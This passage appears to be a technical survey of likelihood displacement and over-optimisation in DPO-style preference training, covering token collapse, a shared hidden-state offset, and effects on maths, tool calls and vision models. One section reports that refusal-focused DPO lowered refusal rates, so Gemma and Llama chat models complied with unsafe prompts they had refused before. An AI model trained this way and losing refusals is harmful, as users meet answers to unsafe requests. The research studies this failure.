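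When the two tokens were opposites, the notable gains went to other spellings of the chosen token. When they were similar in meaning, tokens with a different or opposite meaning also gained. The size of the fall is a poor guide to the harm. The probability of "Yes" in Llama-3-8B fell the most in the table, but this was harmless, while the probability of "No" in Gemma-2B fell by only 0.21 and "yes" was among the tokens that gained.

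For longer responses, Razin and colleagues leave open the question of where the lost probability goes. Their Theorem 7 gives the rate of change for any response whose first token differs from the first tokens of both the chosen and the rejected response. The rate depends on the alignment of that first token's unembedding and on how similar the response's hidden embeddings are to those of the chosen and rejected responses. Each similarity can raise or lower the response's probability, depending on the prediction errors at the two positions. Most of the coefficients on these similarities have a known sign for chosen responses, but not for an arbitrary response.

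### Words that distinguish the pair

Fisch and colleagues get a definite answer for whole responses by using a much simpler bag-of-words model. The model gives each token one adjustable score, regardless of its position or the surrounding words. The probability of a response of fixed length is proportional to the exponential of the sum of its tokens' scores.

With a single pair, each DPO step changes a token's score in proportion to its count in the chosen response minus its count in the rejected one, so every step has the same direction. If all scores start at zero, each token's score always equals its count difference times a number tau, which is the same for all tokens and grows with each step.

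In a small example, the vocabulary has four words, "very", "good", "bad" and "film", and responses are three words long. The chosen response is "very good film" and the rejected one is "very bad film". The count difference, chosen minus rejected, is 1 for "good", −1 for "bad" and 0 for the other two words, so training only raises "good" and lowers "bad".

| tau | Rise in gap (nats) | "very good film" | "very bad film" | "good good good" |
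|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.016 | 0.016 | 0.016 |
| 0.69 | 1.4 | 0.022 | 0.005 | 0.088 |
| 2 | 4 | 0.009 | 0.0002 | 0.47 |
| 4 | 8 | 0.0003 | 0.0000001 | 0.90 |

At beta = 0.1, a gap of 8 nats is a margin of only 0.8. By the time the gap is that large, the model repeats "good" nine times out of ten. It has learned that "good" separates the two responses, but it can't confine the word to the second position, so it puts "good" everywhere.

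The chosen response gains probability at first, which is consistent with Proposition 2 because the proposition is about an upper bound on that probability. Fisch and colleagues obtain the bound by keeping only the largest term in the sum of exponentials that normalises each token's probability, and they prove that the bound never rises when training starts from equal scores. In the example, the bound is exp(−2 × tau), which falls from 1 at the start to 0.0003 at tau = 4. The actual probability starts far below the bound, so it has room to rise before the bound forces it down.

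Proposition 3 identifies the destination. Let the repeated response consist only of the token with the largest count difference. Then

log p(chosen) − log p(repeated) = tau × k

where k is the sum of the count differences of the chosen response's tokens, minus the response length times the largest count difference. It is never positive, so the chosen response can only lose ground. In the example, k is 1 − 3 = −2. If several tokens tie for the largest difference, the probability spreads over all their combinations.

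The chosen response loses the most probability when the two responses are similar. Suppose both have 20 words and differ in one position, and the two words there appear nowhere else in either response. Then k is −19, and for each nat added to the gap, the chosen response loses 9.5 nats relative to the repeated word. With three words, it lost 1 nat.

### Telling the accounts apart

The bag-of-words model is a special case of the embedding account in which every position has the same hidden embedding, the unembeddings have length 1 and are at right angles to each other, and training moves only the hidden embedding. A token's alignment with the pair is then the difference between its counts in the two responses. In both accounts, similarity between the two responses therefore causes the loss of probability, while squeezing depends more on how unlikely the rejected response has become.

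They disagree about one-token responses. If the unembeddings are at right angles, no unseen token aligns with the difference between the chosen and rejected tokens, and the chosen token gains. That makes the OLMo-1B runs a useful test:

| Account | Tokens that should gain | Prediction for "No" over "Never" |
|---|---|---|
| Squeezing | The most likely token in the context | "No" |
| Bag of words | Tokens more frequent in the chosen response | "No" |
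| Embedding geometry | Tokens aligned with W_chosen − W_rejected | Possibly "Yes" |

"No" began with an average probability of 0.85, so in most runs it must have been the most likely token. Pushing "No" up and pushing "Never" down should both have raised the probability of "No", but it fell to 0.01. Ren's reasons why the cancellation might fail don't explain this drop, since these runs had one prompt, one pair and one position. Of the three accounts, only embedding geometry is consistent with this result.

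The evidence from long responses is less clear. The argmax sequence becomes more probable and nearly everything else becomes less probable, as squeezing predicts, while the embedding theory makes no comparable prediction about unrelated text. But the bag-of-words model also concentrates probability on a few tokens, so the argmax sequence would rise there too. The rise favours squeezing only if the tokens that gained were already the most probable before DPO began. To check this, a researcher could record each token's probability and its alignment with the pair at every position before training, and see which better predicts the gains.

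## How long training can end in repeated tokens and broken text

On separable pairs, the margin can keep growing for as long as training continues, but the model's writing usually improves for a while and then gets worse, even though the training loss is still falling. Researchers call this over-optimisation. In the worst cases, the model ends up repeating a single token.

### How quality changes over a run

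Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, trained Pythia models with 1 to 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts. They compared DPO and IPO with SLiC, whose hinge loss falls to zero at a fixed margin, and tried seven values of beta for each. GPT-4 compared the models' summaries with those in the dataset. As the models moved away from the reference model, measured by KL divergence, win rates rose to a peak and then fell under all three methods. Most runs with a low beta peaked within the first quarter of an epoch. The smallest model got worse almost immediately, while the largest showed little or no decline under IPO. SLiC behaved much like DPO, so a loss that stops at a fixed margin does not prevent over-optimisation by itself. Correcting the loss for response length did not prevent the decline either.

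Huang and colleagues varied the number of epochs directly, also on Reddit summaries, with a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model and GPT-4o as the judge. These are DPO's win rates against a baseline, averaged over three seeds:

| beta | 1 epoch | 2 epochs | 4 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 55.8% | 50.3% | 38.0% |
| 0.005 | 14.7% | 3.4% | 0.5% |

Larger models that have already had SFT show the same pattern more slowly. Barla, Nevali and colleagues (2026), in *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution*, ran DPO on three such models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Win rates against the starting model rose for the first few epochs and then dropped considerably. The checkpoint with the lowest held-out loss was not the best one, so developers can't use that loss to find the peak.

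All these runs used a fixed dataset. Chen and colleagues prove that when a model instead trains in rounds on its own samples, IPO and DPO can oscillate or concentrate on very few responses for some settings.

### A model that ranks well and writes "textt"

Win rates show that text gets worse but not what has changed inside the model. *ECHO* (Li, Javanmardi and colleagues, October 2026) traces the most extreme failure to a single vector.

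Their main loss ranks four responses instead of two. Each response's score s is its average log-probability per token, with no reference model, and response 1 is the best:

loss = −(sum over k = 1, 2, 3) log [ exp(beta × s_k) / ( exp(beta × s_k) + … + exp(beta × s_4) ) ]

With only two responses, this becomes SimPO without its target margin. Most of the experiments used a beta of 0.12, far below the 2 to 2.5 that is usual for SimPO.

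Li and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B on 5,383 lists of responses about driving, ranked by how severe the physical consequences would be. They used a LoRA adapter, a small set of trainable weights added to the frozen model, and made three passes over the data. On 600 new lists, the model gave the best of the four responses the highest score 99.5% of the time. But 96% of the texts it generated were degenerate, nearly all of them repeating the token "textt".

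Researchers compared the trained and base models at every position in a set of rejected responses. Of the probability that tokens lost during training, 89% went to "textt", one of the base model's least likely tokens.

Repeating the experiment on 17 base models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters produced 14 collapses within 18 passes over the data. The table shows some of these runs.

| Model | Passes over the data | Share of released probability on top token | Degenerate samples | Dominant token |
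|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 3 | 89% | 96% | "textt" |
| Mistral-7B | 3 | 95% | 100% | asterisks between slashes |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 3 | 88% | 18% | ".scalablytyped" |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 9 | 94% | 99% | an East Asian character fragment |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 9 | 27% | 80% | forms of "collision" |
| OLMo-2-7B | 18 | 90% | 21% | "contador" |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 18 | 44% | 11% | none |

A run counts as collapsed if one token takes most of the released probability or if most samples degenerate. By the second criterion alone, the count would be 11. In Llama-3.1-8B, OLMo-2-7B and Qwen2.5-0.5B, one token dominated at the positions tested, but most samples passed the repetition checks. Li and colleagues point out that such checks miss some failures, such as repetition that starts only after the answer has ended. Of the three models that did not collapse, two were trained for only nine passes.

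In Gemma-2-9B, the chosen responses became slightly more likely, by 0.62 nats per token, yet 11 of the 12 saved samples cycled through forms of the word "crash". A model's text can therefore break down without likelihood displacement.

The collapse also occurs when training updates all the parameters. In that case, its timing depends on the learning rate summed over the steps, much as the margin does under Adam in the linear theory. Li and colleagues used two earlier runs to predict that Llama-2-7B would collapse between steps 200 and 300 of a new run, and it collapsed at step 250. Two further seeds of the main Llama-2 experiments ended on the same tokens as the first, but most other results come from a single seed.

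### Why the loss barely registers the shift

At position t of a response, training changes the final hidden state, called the hidden embedding in earlier sections, by

h_trained(t) − h_base(t) = b + r(t)

Here b, which Li and colleagues call the common-mode offset, is the average change over all positions in a sample of rejected responses, and r(t) is the remainder at position t. In the six runs they checked, the average change for a single response was nearly parallel to b, with a median cosine above 0.97. The offsets for chosen and rejected responses were close to parallel, with cosines from 0.83 to 0.996. Training had therefore moved the hidden states in roughly the same average direction across prompts and responses.

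The loss depends only on differences between scores. Adding b to every hidden state changes the log-probability of a token z by

W_z · b − log( sum over all tokens v of p_v × exp(W_v · b) )

where W_z is the token's unembedding. For a small b, this is about (W_z − W_average) · b. Averaging W_z − W_average over a response's tokens gives one vector for the chosen response and one for the rejected response. To first order, the offset affects the loss for the pair only through its component along the difference between those two vectors. All other directions are almost free.

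A large offset can lower both scores through the second term of the formula. Suppose the base model gives some rare token a probability of exp(−20), about two in a billion. If the offset raises that token's logit by 10 and leaves the others alone, its probability rises to only about 0.00005. If the offset raises the logit by 30, the rare token becomes about 22,000 times as likely as all the others combined, and the log-probability of each other token falls by 10 nats. When this happens at every position, both responses lose 10 nats per token and the difference between their scores stays the same.

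Li and colleagues measured the effect by adding the trained offset to the base model's hidden states. In four collapsing runs, the offset lowered the scores of both chosen and rejected responses by 15 to 65 nats per token, but changed the difference between them by only 0.2 to 2.7 nats in an average list. At beta = 0.12, 2.7 nats is a margin of about 0.3. Random vectors of the same length lowered the scores by at most about 2 nats.

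This explains why the loss does so little to stop the offset, but not why the offset grows. The offset can grow without ranking, since training on the chosen responses alone also produced a shared offset, about 60% as long as the one in the main Llama-2 run. That offset raised no token's logit by more than 3.4, so no token took over. The ranking loss seems to determine the offset's direction and length.

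### When one token takes over

The output layer is linear, so the offset adds the same amount, W_z · b, to token z's logit at every position. Tokens gain most when their unembeddings are long or point in the direction of b. In the adapter runs on driving data, most of the dominant tokens had unembeddings in the longest 1% and never occurred in WikiText-103, a collection of about 100 million tokens from Wikipedia. But dominant tokens need not be rare, since Llama-2-7B collapsed onto "Conf", an ordinary word fragment, on UltraFeedback.

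A token takes over when its gain from the offset exceeds the gap between its log-probability and that of the base model's most likely token. Li and colleagues call the ratio of gain to gap the dose. In the example above, the gap is log(0.5) + 20, or 19.3 nats, so a gain of 10 is a dose of 0.52 and a gain of 30 is a dose of 1.55.

Across 510 checkpoints from ten collapsing models, no token was the favourite at more than half of the rejected positions while its median dose was below 1. This is partly arithmetic, since a token can't overtake another without closing the gap, but it also shows that the remainder r(t) did not close the gap instead. A dose above 1 isn't always enough. In Llama-3.2-3B, the fragment "e" reached a median dose of 2.75 but was the favourite at only 29% of positions.

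The gaps were typically 17 to 39 nats, so the base model had typically assigned its top token at least 24 million times the probability of the token that later became dominant. This fits the embedding account better than the squeezing effect, which would have shifted probability to tokens that were already likely.

### Isolating, hiding, injecting and removing the offset

Li and colleagues used four tests to check whether the offset causes the collapse. In the first, they added the offset b alone to the base model's hidden states, which made the dominant token the most likely one at nearly every rejected position. Adding only the remainders r(t) rarely did. In the driving run, the offset alone lowered the log-probability of the chosen responses by 65 nats per token, whereas training as a whole lowered it by 21, so the remainder was partly reversing the drop.

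They also subtracted the offset from the hidden states during training, before computing the scores of rejected responses. As a result, pointing the offset at one token no longer lowered those scores. In the main Llama-2 run, the offset kept most of its length but turned away from the vocabulary, and no token came to dominate the output.

Injecting the trained offset into an untrained copy of the base model produced the repeated token on every held-out prompt, while random vectors of the same length did not. When the researchers first removed the part of the offset that pointed toward the dominant token, the model repeated a different token instead.

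As the collapsed Llama-2 model generated text, subtracting half of the offset's effect on the logits reduced degenerate outputs from 100% to 0% on 60 held-out prompts. Lowering only the dominant token's logit left 22% of outputs degenerate, because a rare Cyrillic token took its place. The repaired model wrote normal text but did not use the training data's answer format, which it had never learned.

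The experiments that isolate, inject and remove the offset show that, once fully formed, it is enough to produce the collapse, and that removing it ends the collapse. Only the experiment that hides the offset tests how the collapse develops during training.

### How far each loss keeps pushing

At a margin of 5, the gradient weight is about 1% of its initial value. Li and colleagues take this as the practical stopping point and convert it into nats per token. For scores averaged over tokens, the stopping margin per token is

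5 / beta

and for scores summed over the response, as in DPO, it is

5 / (beta × response length)

The main loss, with beta = 0.12, therefore keeps widening the gap until the chosen response leads by about 42 nats per token. The corresponding lead is 0.3 nats per token for DPO, with beta = 0.1 and responses of 182 tokens (the average in the paper's UltraFeedback pairs). For SimPO at the paper's settings, it is 2.4, including the target margin.

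The table compares these losses on the same UltraFeedback pairs. Runs start from the base version of Llama-2-7B and train an adapter unless stated otherwise. The win rate is the share of 300 prompts on which a public reward model scored the trained model's response higher than the starting model's.

| Loss | Passes | Stopping margin (nats per token) | Dose | Degenerate samples | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
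| Averaged scores, beta = 0.12 | 3 | 42 | 1.92 | 99% | 25% |
| Same, with a reference model | 9 | 42 | 4.53 | 99% | 17% |
| SimPO | 3 | 2.4 | 0.29 | 0.7% | 7% |
| SimPO | 9 | 2.4 | 0.53 | 28% | 6% |
| SimPO, all parameters | 9 | 2.4 | 1.29 | 80% | 7% |
| SimPO, all parameters, Llama-3.1-8B | 9 | 2.4 | 1.30 | 86% | 3% |
| SimPO, all parameters, Llama-3-8B after SFT | 3 | 3.0 | 0.15 | 1.3% | 63% |
| SimPO, all parameters, Llama-3-8B after SFT | 9 | 3.0 | 0.19 | 0% | 34% |
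| DPO, beta = 0.1 | 3 | 0.3 | 0.08 | 3% | 68% |
| DPO, beta = 0.1 | 9 | 0.3 | 0.12 | 1% | 66% |

DPO stayed far below the threshold even after nine passes. Li and colleagues attribute this to the low stopping margin. DPO's reference model can't be the reason, because adding one to the averaged loss did not prevent the collapse. The fairest comparison is between the two nine-pass adapter runs, where 28% of SimPO's samples and 1% of DPO's were degenerate. The SimPO runs that crossed the threshold updated all the parameters, and the table has no nine-pass DPO run that did so.

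The stopping margin is only part of the explanation, however. Li and colleagues also ran DPO with beta as low as 0.0003, for which their formula gives a stopping margin of about 92 nats per token, and the dose still did not pass 1. Summing the scores instead of averaging them must therefore also matter in some other way.

SimPO's three-pass run failed in another way. Hardly any of its samples were repetitive, but the reward model scored the base model's response higher on 93% of prompts. The released probability had spread over many unlikely tokens, and the model produced strings of unrelated words. Adding SimPO's offset to the base model did not reproduce this, so something other than the offset must be the cause. Runs using averaged scores with beta at 1 or 10 failed in the same way, although their stopping margins are only 5 and 0.5 nats per token.

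Starting from an SFT model helps but doesn't remove the problem. With SimPO's published settings, three passes improved such a model. After nine passes, the reward model scored the starting model's response higher than the trained model's on about two thirds of prompts, though no token had come to dominate.

DPO's good results in Li and colleagues' study are relative to a base model that had never learned to follow instructions. Barla and colleagues compared DPO with an SFT model, which is a harder standard, and found that its win rate fell over many epochs. *TD-DPO* (2026), on dialogue for autism intervention, reports a milder warning sign. After DPO, the model gave a lower probability than the SFT model to stopping where a reference response ends.

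The formula also suggests that DPO should be much riskier on very short responses. In *Antislop*, Paech, Roush and colleagues (2025) used DPO to stop Gemma-3-12B from overusing certain phrases. Each response was a single token, either the start of an overused phrase or an alternative to it. With a length of 1 and beta = 0.1, the stopping margin is 50 nats per token. Writing quality fell sharply, with severe repetition and incoherence, once the model preferred the alternative in more than 40% of pairs. Raising beta to 1, which lowers the stopping margin to 5 nats, reduced the damage but made the model worse at avoiding the phrases. Paech and colleagues did not measure a shared offset, so the damage may have had another cause.

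### Penalties on the offset

Li and colleagues' remedy hides the offset from the rejected responses' scores and adds a penalty on its length, on the largest logit gain it produces, or on both. On driving data they also keep an NLL term, which directly rewards a high probability for the chosen response. They compared this with three existing safeguards, each added to the four-response ranking loss: an NLL term alone, N-DPO, which holds average log-probabilities near the reference model's, and DPO-Positive, which penalises a chosen response for falling below its reference probability. These are the results for Llama-2-7B after nine passes:

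| Safeguard | Share of released probability on top token | Degenerate samples |
|---|---|---|
| NLL term alone | 71% | 2% |
| N-DPO | 78% | 18% |
| DPO-Positive | 81% | 24% |
| Offset control with NLL term | 20% | 6–12% |

With offset control, the top token was ordinary instead of rare. Offset control also prevented collapse in Mistral-7B, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, and the models still ordered 94–96% of held-out pairs correctly.

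The case for offset control over a plain NLL term is weaker when judged by the generated text. The NLL run had the fewest degenerate samples, because its dominant token appeared only after the answer was complete. On UltraFeedback, the remedy won 65% of comparisons with the base model, against 64% for the NLL term alone. Without the NLL term, hiding the offset and penalising its largest logit gain won only 17%.

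The penalties also work less well in longer runs. After two OLMo models had trained for 18 passes, probability escaped through the remainder r(t) instead of the offset. Penalising the remainder solved this for OLMo-3-7B, but OLMo-2-7B began cycling through related words.

### Ranking accuracy and judged quality

Across 17 Llama-2 runs on UltraFeedback, Li and colleagues found that the models that ranked held-out responses best tended to write the worst text. The rank correlation between pairwise accuracy and win rate was −0.78 with one reward model and −0.79 with another. A SimPO run that trained all parameters for nine passes ordered 76% of pairs correctly but won 7% of comparisons, while DPO ordered 63–64% correctly and won about two thirds.

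Much of this correlation comes from comparing different losses, so it doesn't mean better ranking always harms a model. Tripling the length of DPO training raised accuracy by one point and lowered the win rate by two. The effect was clearer for SimPO after SFT, where going from three passes to nine raised accuracy from 67% to 75% and cut the win rate from 63% to 34%. In the earlier Reddit experiments, Rafailov and colleagues found little or no relation between ranking accuracy and win rate for DPO and SLiC. Both studies suggest that ranking accuracy is a poor guide to when to stop training.

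The offset may give an earlier warning. In seven of nine models that collapsed, the token that eventually dominated was among the eight that gained most from the offset before it took over, in one case 1,200 steps before. Li and colleagues found this by examining completed runs and have not yet used it to stop a run before it collapsed.

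## When falling likelihood does harm in practice and when it does not

Most DPO runs stop long before the model starts repeating itself. Many still leave the chosen responses less likely than they were before training, and the model may end up better or worse. The clearest example of harm so far comes from an experiment meant to make models safer.

### Refusals that turned into compliance

Razin and colleagues used DPO to train two chat models, Gemma-2B-IT and Llama-3-8B-Instruct, to refuse unsafe requests. Both models already refused most of them. The prompts came from SORRY-Bench, a collection of requests that a safe model should decline. Each model wrote two responses to each prompt, and a judge model labelled each response as a refusal or a non-refusal. If only one was a refusal, it became the preferred response. Otherwise, a general-purpose reward model chose the preferred response.

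Because the models refused so often, both responses were refusals for more than 70% of the prompts. Most pairs therefore taught the model to prefer one refusal to another, much like the single-token pairs that ranked "No" above "Never". On the training prompts, refusal rates changed as follows:

| Model | Before DPO | After DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2B-IT | 80.5% | 54.8% |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 74.4% | 33.4% |

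Refusal rates on held-out prompts fell by similar amounts. The chosen responses lost probability in both models, and after training the models complied with some prompts that they had refused twice before. The only aim here was to make the models refuse, whereas safety training often has to balance refusals against helpfulness. When both responses in a pair were of the same type, picking the winner at random gave similar results, so the reward model's rankings don't explain the drop.

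Razin and colleagues also trained on "gold" responses, which various other models wrote and human raters labelled. With this data, the chosen responses gained probability and refusal rates did not drop. The comparison changes the source of the responses, the source of the labels, and how similar the two responses in each pair are, so it can't isolate the effect of any one change.

Another test used only same-type pairs, in which both responses were refusals or both were non-refusals. These pairs also tended to have the highest CHES scores. Refusal rates dropped when the models trained on either type alone. The simplest explanation, that probability moves from chosen refusals to harmful answers, does not easily explain the drop after training on non-refusal pairs, because those pairs contain no chosen refusals. Training on them may have made compliance more likely overall, even as the chosen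 answers themselves lost probability.

Developers who train a model in several rounds on its own samples can run into the same problem. After the first round, most of the model's answers may be acceptable, so more of the new pairs will rank one good answer above another.

### Mathematics and science questions

A mathematics problem usually has one correct answer, so it leaves less room for harmless displacement than a chat prompt does. In *Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization*, Pang, Yuan and colleagues (2024) trained Llama-2-70B-Chat on pairs of its own solutions, in which the chosen solution had the right final answer and the rejected one had a wrong answer. For GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, they sampled 30 solutions to each of about 7,500 problems and built 55,000 to 60,000 pairs. They trained for at most 5,000 steps of 16 pairs, or less than one and a half passes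 through the data.

They ran similar experiments on MATH, a set of competition problems, and ARC-Challenge, a set of multiple-choice science questions. These are the shares of test questions that each model answered correctly:

| Training | GSM8K | MATH | ARC-Challenge |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (chat model) | 55.6% | 12.5% | 77.8% |
| DPO from the chat model | 61.8% | 12.4% | 82.8% |
| SFT on the chosen solutions | 65.2% | 16.8% | 79.8% |
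| DPO after that SFT | 60.3% | 10.5% | 83.5% |

Running DPO after SFT undid all of the SFT gain on MATH and about half of it on GSM8K, but added 3.7 points on ARC-Challenge. SFT alone beat DPO started from the chat model on both mathematics datasets.

On GSM8K, the log-probability of the chosen solutions fell during DPO, especially when training started from the SFT model. With an NLL term in the loss, it rose, and accuracy reached 73.1%. This fits the idea that displacement hurts accuracy, but the results on MATH and ARC-Challenge fit it less well. On both, the log-probability of the chosen solutions barely rose during DPO, yet accuracy fell on MATH and rose on ARC-Challenge. Pang and colleagues show only one plot for each of these two datasets, so it is unclear whether the chosen solutions behaved the same way from both starting points.

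SFT on the correct solutions alone also raised the log-probability of the incorrect ones, to nearly the same level. The gradients for correct and incorrect solutions must therefore have pointed in similar directions, which is the similarity that matters for the inner-product condition. Lowering the log-probability of an incorrect solution would then also tend to lower that of the correct one.

Small changes in probability can also do more damage in a long calculation than in a chat response. If a model gets each step of a ten-step solution right with probability 0.98, it gets all ten right 82% of the time. If training shifts 3 percentage points of probability at each step to wrong continuations, that figure drops to 60%. In a chat response, the same shift might only change the wording. Multiple-choice accuracy is also less sensitive to such shifts, because flawed reasoning can still end on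 the right option, and a blind guess among four options is right a quarter of the time.

### Tool calls after 100 and 150 steps

*Self-Evolution for Multi-Turn Tool-Calling Agents via Divergence-Point Preference Learning* (Tang, 2026) trained Qwen3.5-9B to handle customer-service requests by calling software tools, for example to look up or cancel a booking. Tang took tasks that the model had sometimes completed and sometimes failed, and found the turn where a successful and a failed attempt diverged. The next action in the successful attempt became the chosen response, and the one in the failed attempt became the rejected response. This produced only 161 pairs.

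Tang ran DPO in 16 configurations and tested the resulting models on tau2-bench, a benchmark of 375 customer-service tasks. Three of the runs show the pattern:

| Steps | Learning rate | beta | Chosen log-ratio | Margin | Pairs ordered correctly | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.000005 | 0.20 | +0.03 | 2.83 | 93% | Best overall score |
| 150 | 0.000005 | 0.20 | −0.28 | 3.93 | 91% | Banking score fell to 0.01 |
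| 150 | 0.000008 | 0.15 | −1.16 | 5.05 | 94% | Severe losses on airline and retail tasks |

A developer choosing among these three by margin or ranking accuracy would have picked the third. Tang found that, across the 16 configurations, models improved when the chosen log-ratio stayed positive and lost earlier abilities when it turned negative.

A fall in the chosen log-ratio may be a good warning sign here without causing the damage. Under Tang's definition, the worst run lowered the chosen response's log-probability by only 1.16 nats. If the figures include the factor beta, as the logs of common DPO software do, the fall was 7.7 nats, which is still modest. Both failed runs also trained for longer, about seven passes through the pairs instead of five, and one used a higher learning rate. Either change could have both caused the forgetting and lowered the chosen log-ratio.

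The best run also brought only a small benefit, raising the average score from 0.338 to 0.355 on the same set of tasks that supplied the training pairs. An earlier DPO model had lowered the score from 0.349 to 0.296. Tang attributes that drop to training the model without the planning instructions it received during testing.

### Why some fall is expected

Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024), in *From r to Q*, argue that chosen responses should lose probability when DPO follows SFT on those same responses. Their argument starts from an identity. For responses sampled from the reference model,

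average of log( p / p_ref ) = −KL( p_ref ‖ p )

The right-hand side is zero before training and negative once the trained model differs from the reference model. Responses typical of the reference model must therefore lose log-probability on average under the trained model, whatever it has learned. If the reference model was fine-tuned (SFT) on the chosen responses, its own responses will roughly resemble them, so the chosen responses should lose log-probability too.

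The average log-probability of the reference model's answers can fall even when training improves the model. Suppose the reference model gives each of four answers a probability of 0.25, and training raises the best one to 0.7 and lowers the others to 0.1 each. The trained model gives the best answer nearly three times as often, but the average change in log-probability is 0.25 × log 2.8 + 0.75 × log 0.4, or −0.43 nats.

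The identity also applies to pairs that developers sample from the reference model, as in the refusal experiment. Take new pairs that played no part in training, and let G be the average number of nats by which training has widened their log-probability gap. The average changes are then

- G/2 − KL for the chosen responses, and
- −G/2 − KL for the rejected responses,

where KL is the divergence above. The chosen responses fall whenever this divergence exceeds half the widening of the gap. A divergence that averages 0.05 nats per token adds up to 10 nats over a response of 200 tokens. If the gap has widened by 14 nats, the chosen response loses 3 nats and the rejected one loses 17.

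Rafailov and colleagues trained Pythia 2.8B with DPO on Reddit summaries, with and without SFT first. After SFT, the chosen and rejected log-ratios both declined as the margin grew. Without SFT, the chosen log-ratio stayed above zero and the average of the two had no clear trend. These results match the prediction, but Razin and colleagues also saw displacement in runs without SFT.

The argument has other limits. SFT never reproduces the distribution of chosen responses exactly, so DPO could in principle raise the probability of the chosen responses in the dataset while lowering that of similar responses. The identity also holds for a model that has become worse, and it doesn't limit how far the likelihood can fall. Rafailov and colleagues warn that lowering the probability of all the data in favour of extrapolated responses could cause overfitting.

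### Chat models that improve while the chosen responses fall

Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *DPO-Shift*, measured displacement on pairs held out from training. They started with versions of Llama 3 8B and Qwen 2 7B that had undergone SFT on a different dataset, then ran DPO for one pass through UltraFeedback. On average, both the chosen and the rejected responses in the held-out UltraFeedback pairs became less likely.

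Both models still improved on MT-Bench, a set of multi-turn questions whose answers GPT-4o graded out of 10. Llama's score rose from 5.64 to 6.51 and Qwen's from 5.88 to 6.88.

A comparison with a variant of DPO suggests that a model can tolerate considerable displacement without scoring worse on this test. The variant gives the rejected response 5% less weight in the loss. Perplexity (the exponential of the average negative log-probability per token) on held-out chosen responses was 19.0 after DPO and 4.5 with the variant. The difference in log-probability is about 1.4 nats per token, or nearly 290 nats over a 200-token response. Yet the variant scored 6.44 with Llama and 6.88 with Qwen, no better than DPO.

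Yang and colleagues nevertheless prefer the variant. They found that DPO tended to produce longer and less meaningful answers, and a judge model favoured the variant in direct comparisons. But the judge also saw the dataset's own answer and was told to reward closeness to it. This gives an advantage to a model that has kept such answers likely, so the judge's preference is weak evidence that displacement made the answers worse.

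Increasing the rejected response's weight by 5% instead had a dramatic effect, and Llama 3 8B soon produced unreadable text. The margin in that case is

beta × ( chosen log-ratio − 1.05 × rejected log-ratio )

If the log-likelihood of each response falls by 100 nats, this margin grows by 5 × beta. The shift leaves the ordinary DPO loss unchanged but directly lowers this loss.

In *Understanding Likelihood Over-optimisation in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Shi, Land and colleagues (2024) studied how chosen log-probability relates to quality across many runs. They trained Cohere's Command R models, with 7 and 35 billion parameters, using six settings each of DPO, IPO and a hinge loss. Training lasted at most one pass through UltraFeedback or a larger in-house dataset. A reward model then estimated how likely each model's responses were to beat those of GPT-3.5-Turbo on 433 prompts.

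Neither the highest chosen log-probabilities nor the widest gaps reliably gave the best results. A quadratic curve fitted win probability against log-probability with about 25% less error than a straight line for both model sizes. A quadratic always fits at least as well as a line, but the pattern was similar against four other opponents.

The kind of task also mattered. Models that gave the chosen responses a higher probability tended to recall facts better, while models that gave them a somewhat lower probability tended to produce more varied output and better answers to open-ended prompts. This is consistent with the contrast between mathematics and chat, because factual questions, like mathematics problems, have few acceptable answers.

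The benefit of lower probabilities had a limit. With DPO and IPO, the runs with excessively wide gaps got worse after about 1,000 steps, roughly halfway through UltraFeedback. Shi and colleagues propose two warning signs, both of which concern the ten tokens that the model considers most likely at each position:

- **Entropy that starts to fall.** Entropy measures how evenly probability is spread among the ten tokens. It rises at first, as the tokens of the chosen response lose their lead. A later fall means that other tokens have taken the lead.
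- **A shrinking total probability.** If the ten tokens together lose probability, the model samples unlikely tokens more often, and its text becomes more random. It may, for example, switch between languages.

*AIPO* (2024) describes a DPO variant for training in several rounds. Its performance also improved while the chosen and rejected responses both lost log-probability. The final method still adds an NLL term because rapid changes in the output distribution might make training unstable. According to Shi and colleagues, the developers of Llama 3.1 and Nvidia's Nemotron also added an NLL term, to preserve the desired formatting and stop the chosen responses from losing probability.

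DPO also improves more recent small models. In *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested three of them on AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard, where a judge model compares each response with one from a baseline model. The AlpacaEval 2 win rates correct for response length.

| Model | AlpacaEval 2, before → after DPO | Arena-Hard, before → after DPO |
|---|---|---|
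| Qwen3-4B-Base after SFT | 12.7% → 15.3% | 16.2% → 29.3% |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 11.2% → 11.7% | 9.8% → 11.6% |
| Gemma-3-4B-it | 34.5% → 38.3% | 54.8% → 56.9% |

These figures show DPO's overall effect, whether or not the chosen responses lost probability during training. Llama's gains are small. Arena-Hard scores are not corrected for length, so longer answers may account for some of the improvement on that benchmark.

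### Models that read images

Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue in *ACPO* that displacement makes vision-language models describe things that are not in the picture. Lowering the likelihood of the rejected response can also lower the likelihood of correct words about the image that both responses share, and the model may then rely more on what usually appears in similar text.

Huang and colleagues trained InternVL3 models with 8 and 14 billion parameters for one pass through about 320,000 pairs. Under DPO, the chosen reward, which is beta times the log-ratio, rose early in training and then declined to about +2, while the rejected reward fell to about −25. They call this likelihood displacement, but the chosen reward fell only from its mid-training peak and stayed above its starting value of zero. At their beta of 0.1, the chosen responses ended about 20 nats more likely than under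 the reference model, and the rejected ones about 250 nats less likely.

The effects on behaviour were mixed. On POPE, which tests whether a model claims to see objects that are absent, the larger model's score fell from 88.5 to 86.9 and the smaller one's from 88.8 to 86.9. On a test of following instructions about images, the larger model's score rose from 0.48 to 0.50.

Huang and colleagues' method kept the chosen reward near +10 and raised the larger model's POPE score to 89.2, which supports their explanation. The IPO results fit it less well. IPO hardly changed the chosen reward in their training curves. The larger model kept its POPE score, but the smaller model's score fell to 85.6, below its score under DPO. Unless the rewards behaved differently in the smaller model, something other than a decline in the chosen reward must have caused that drop.

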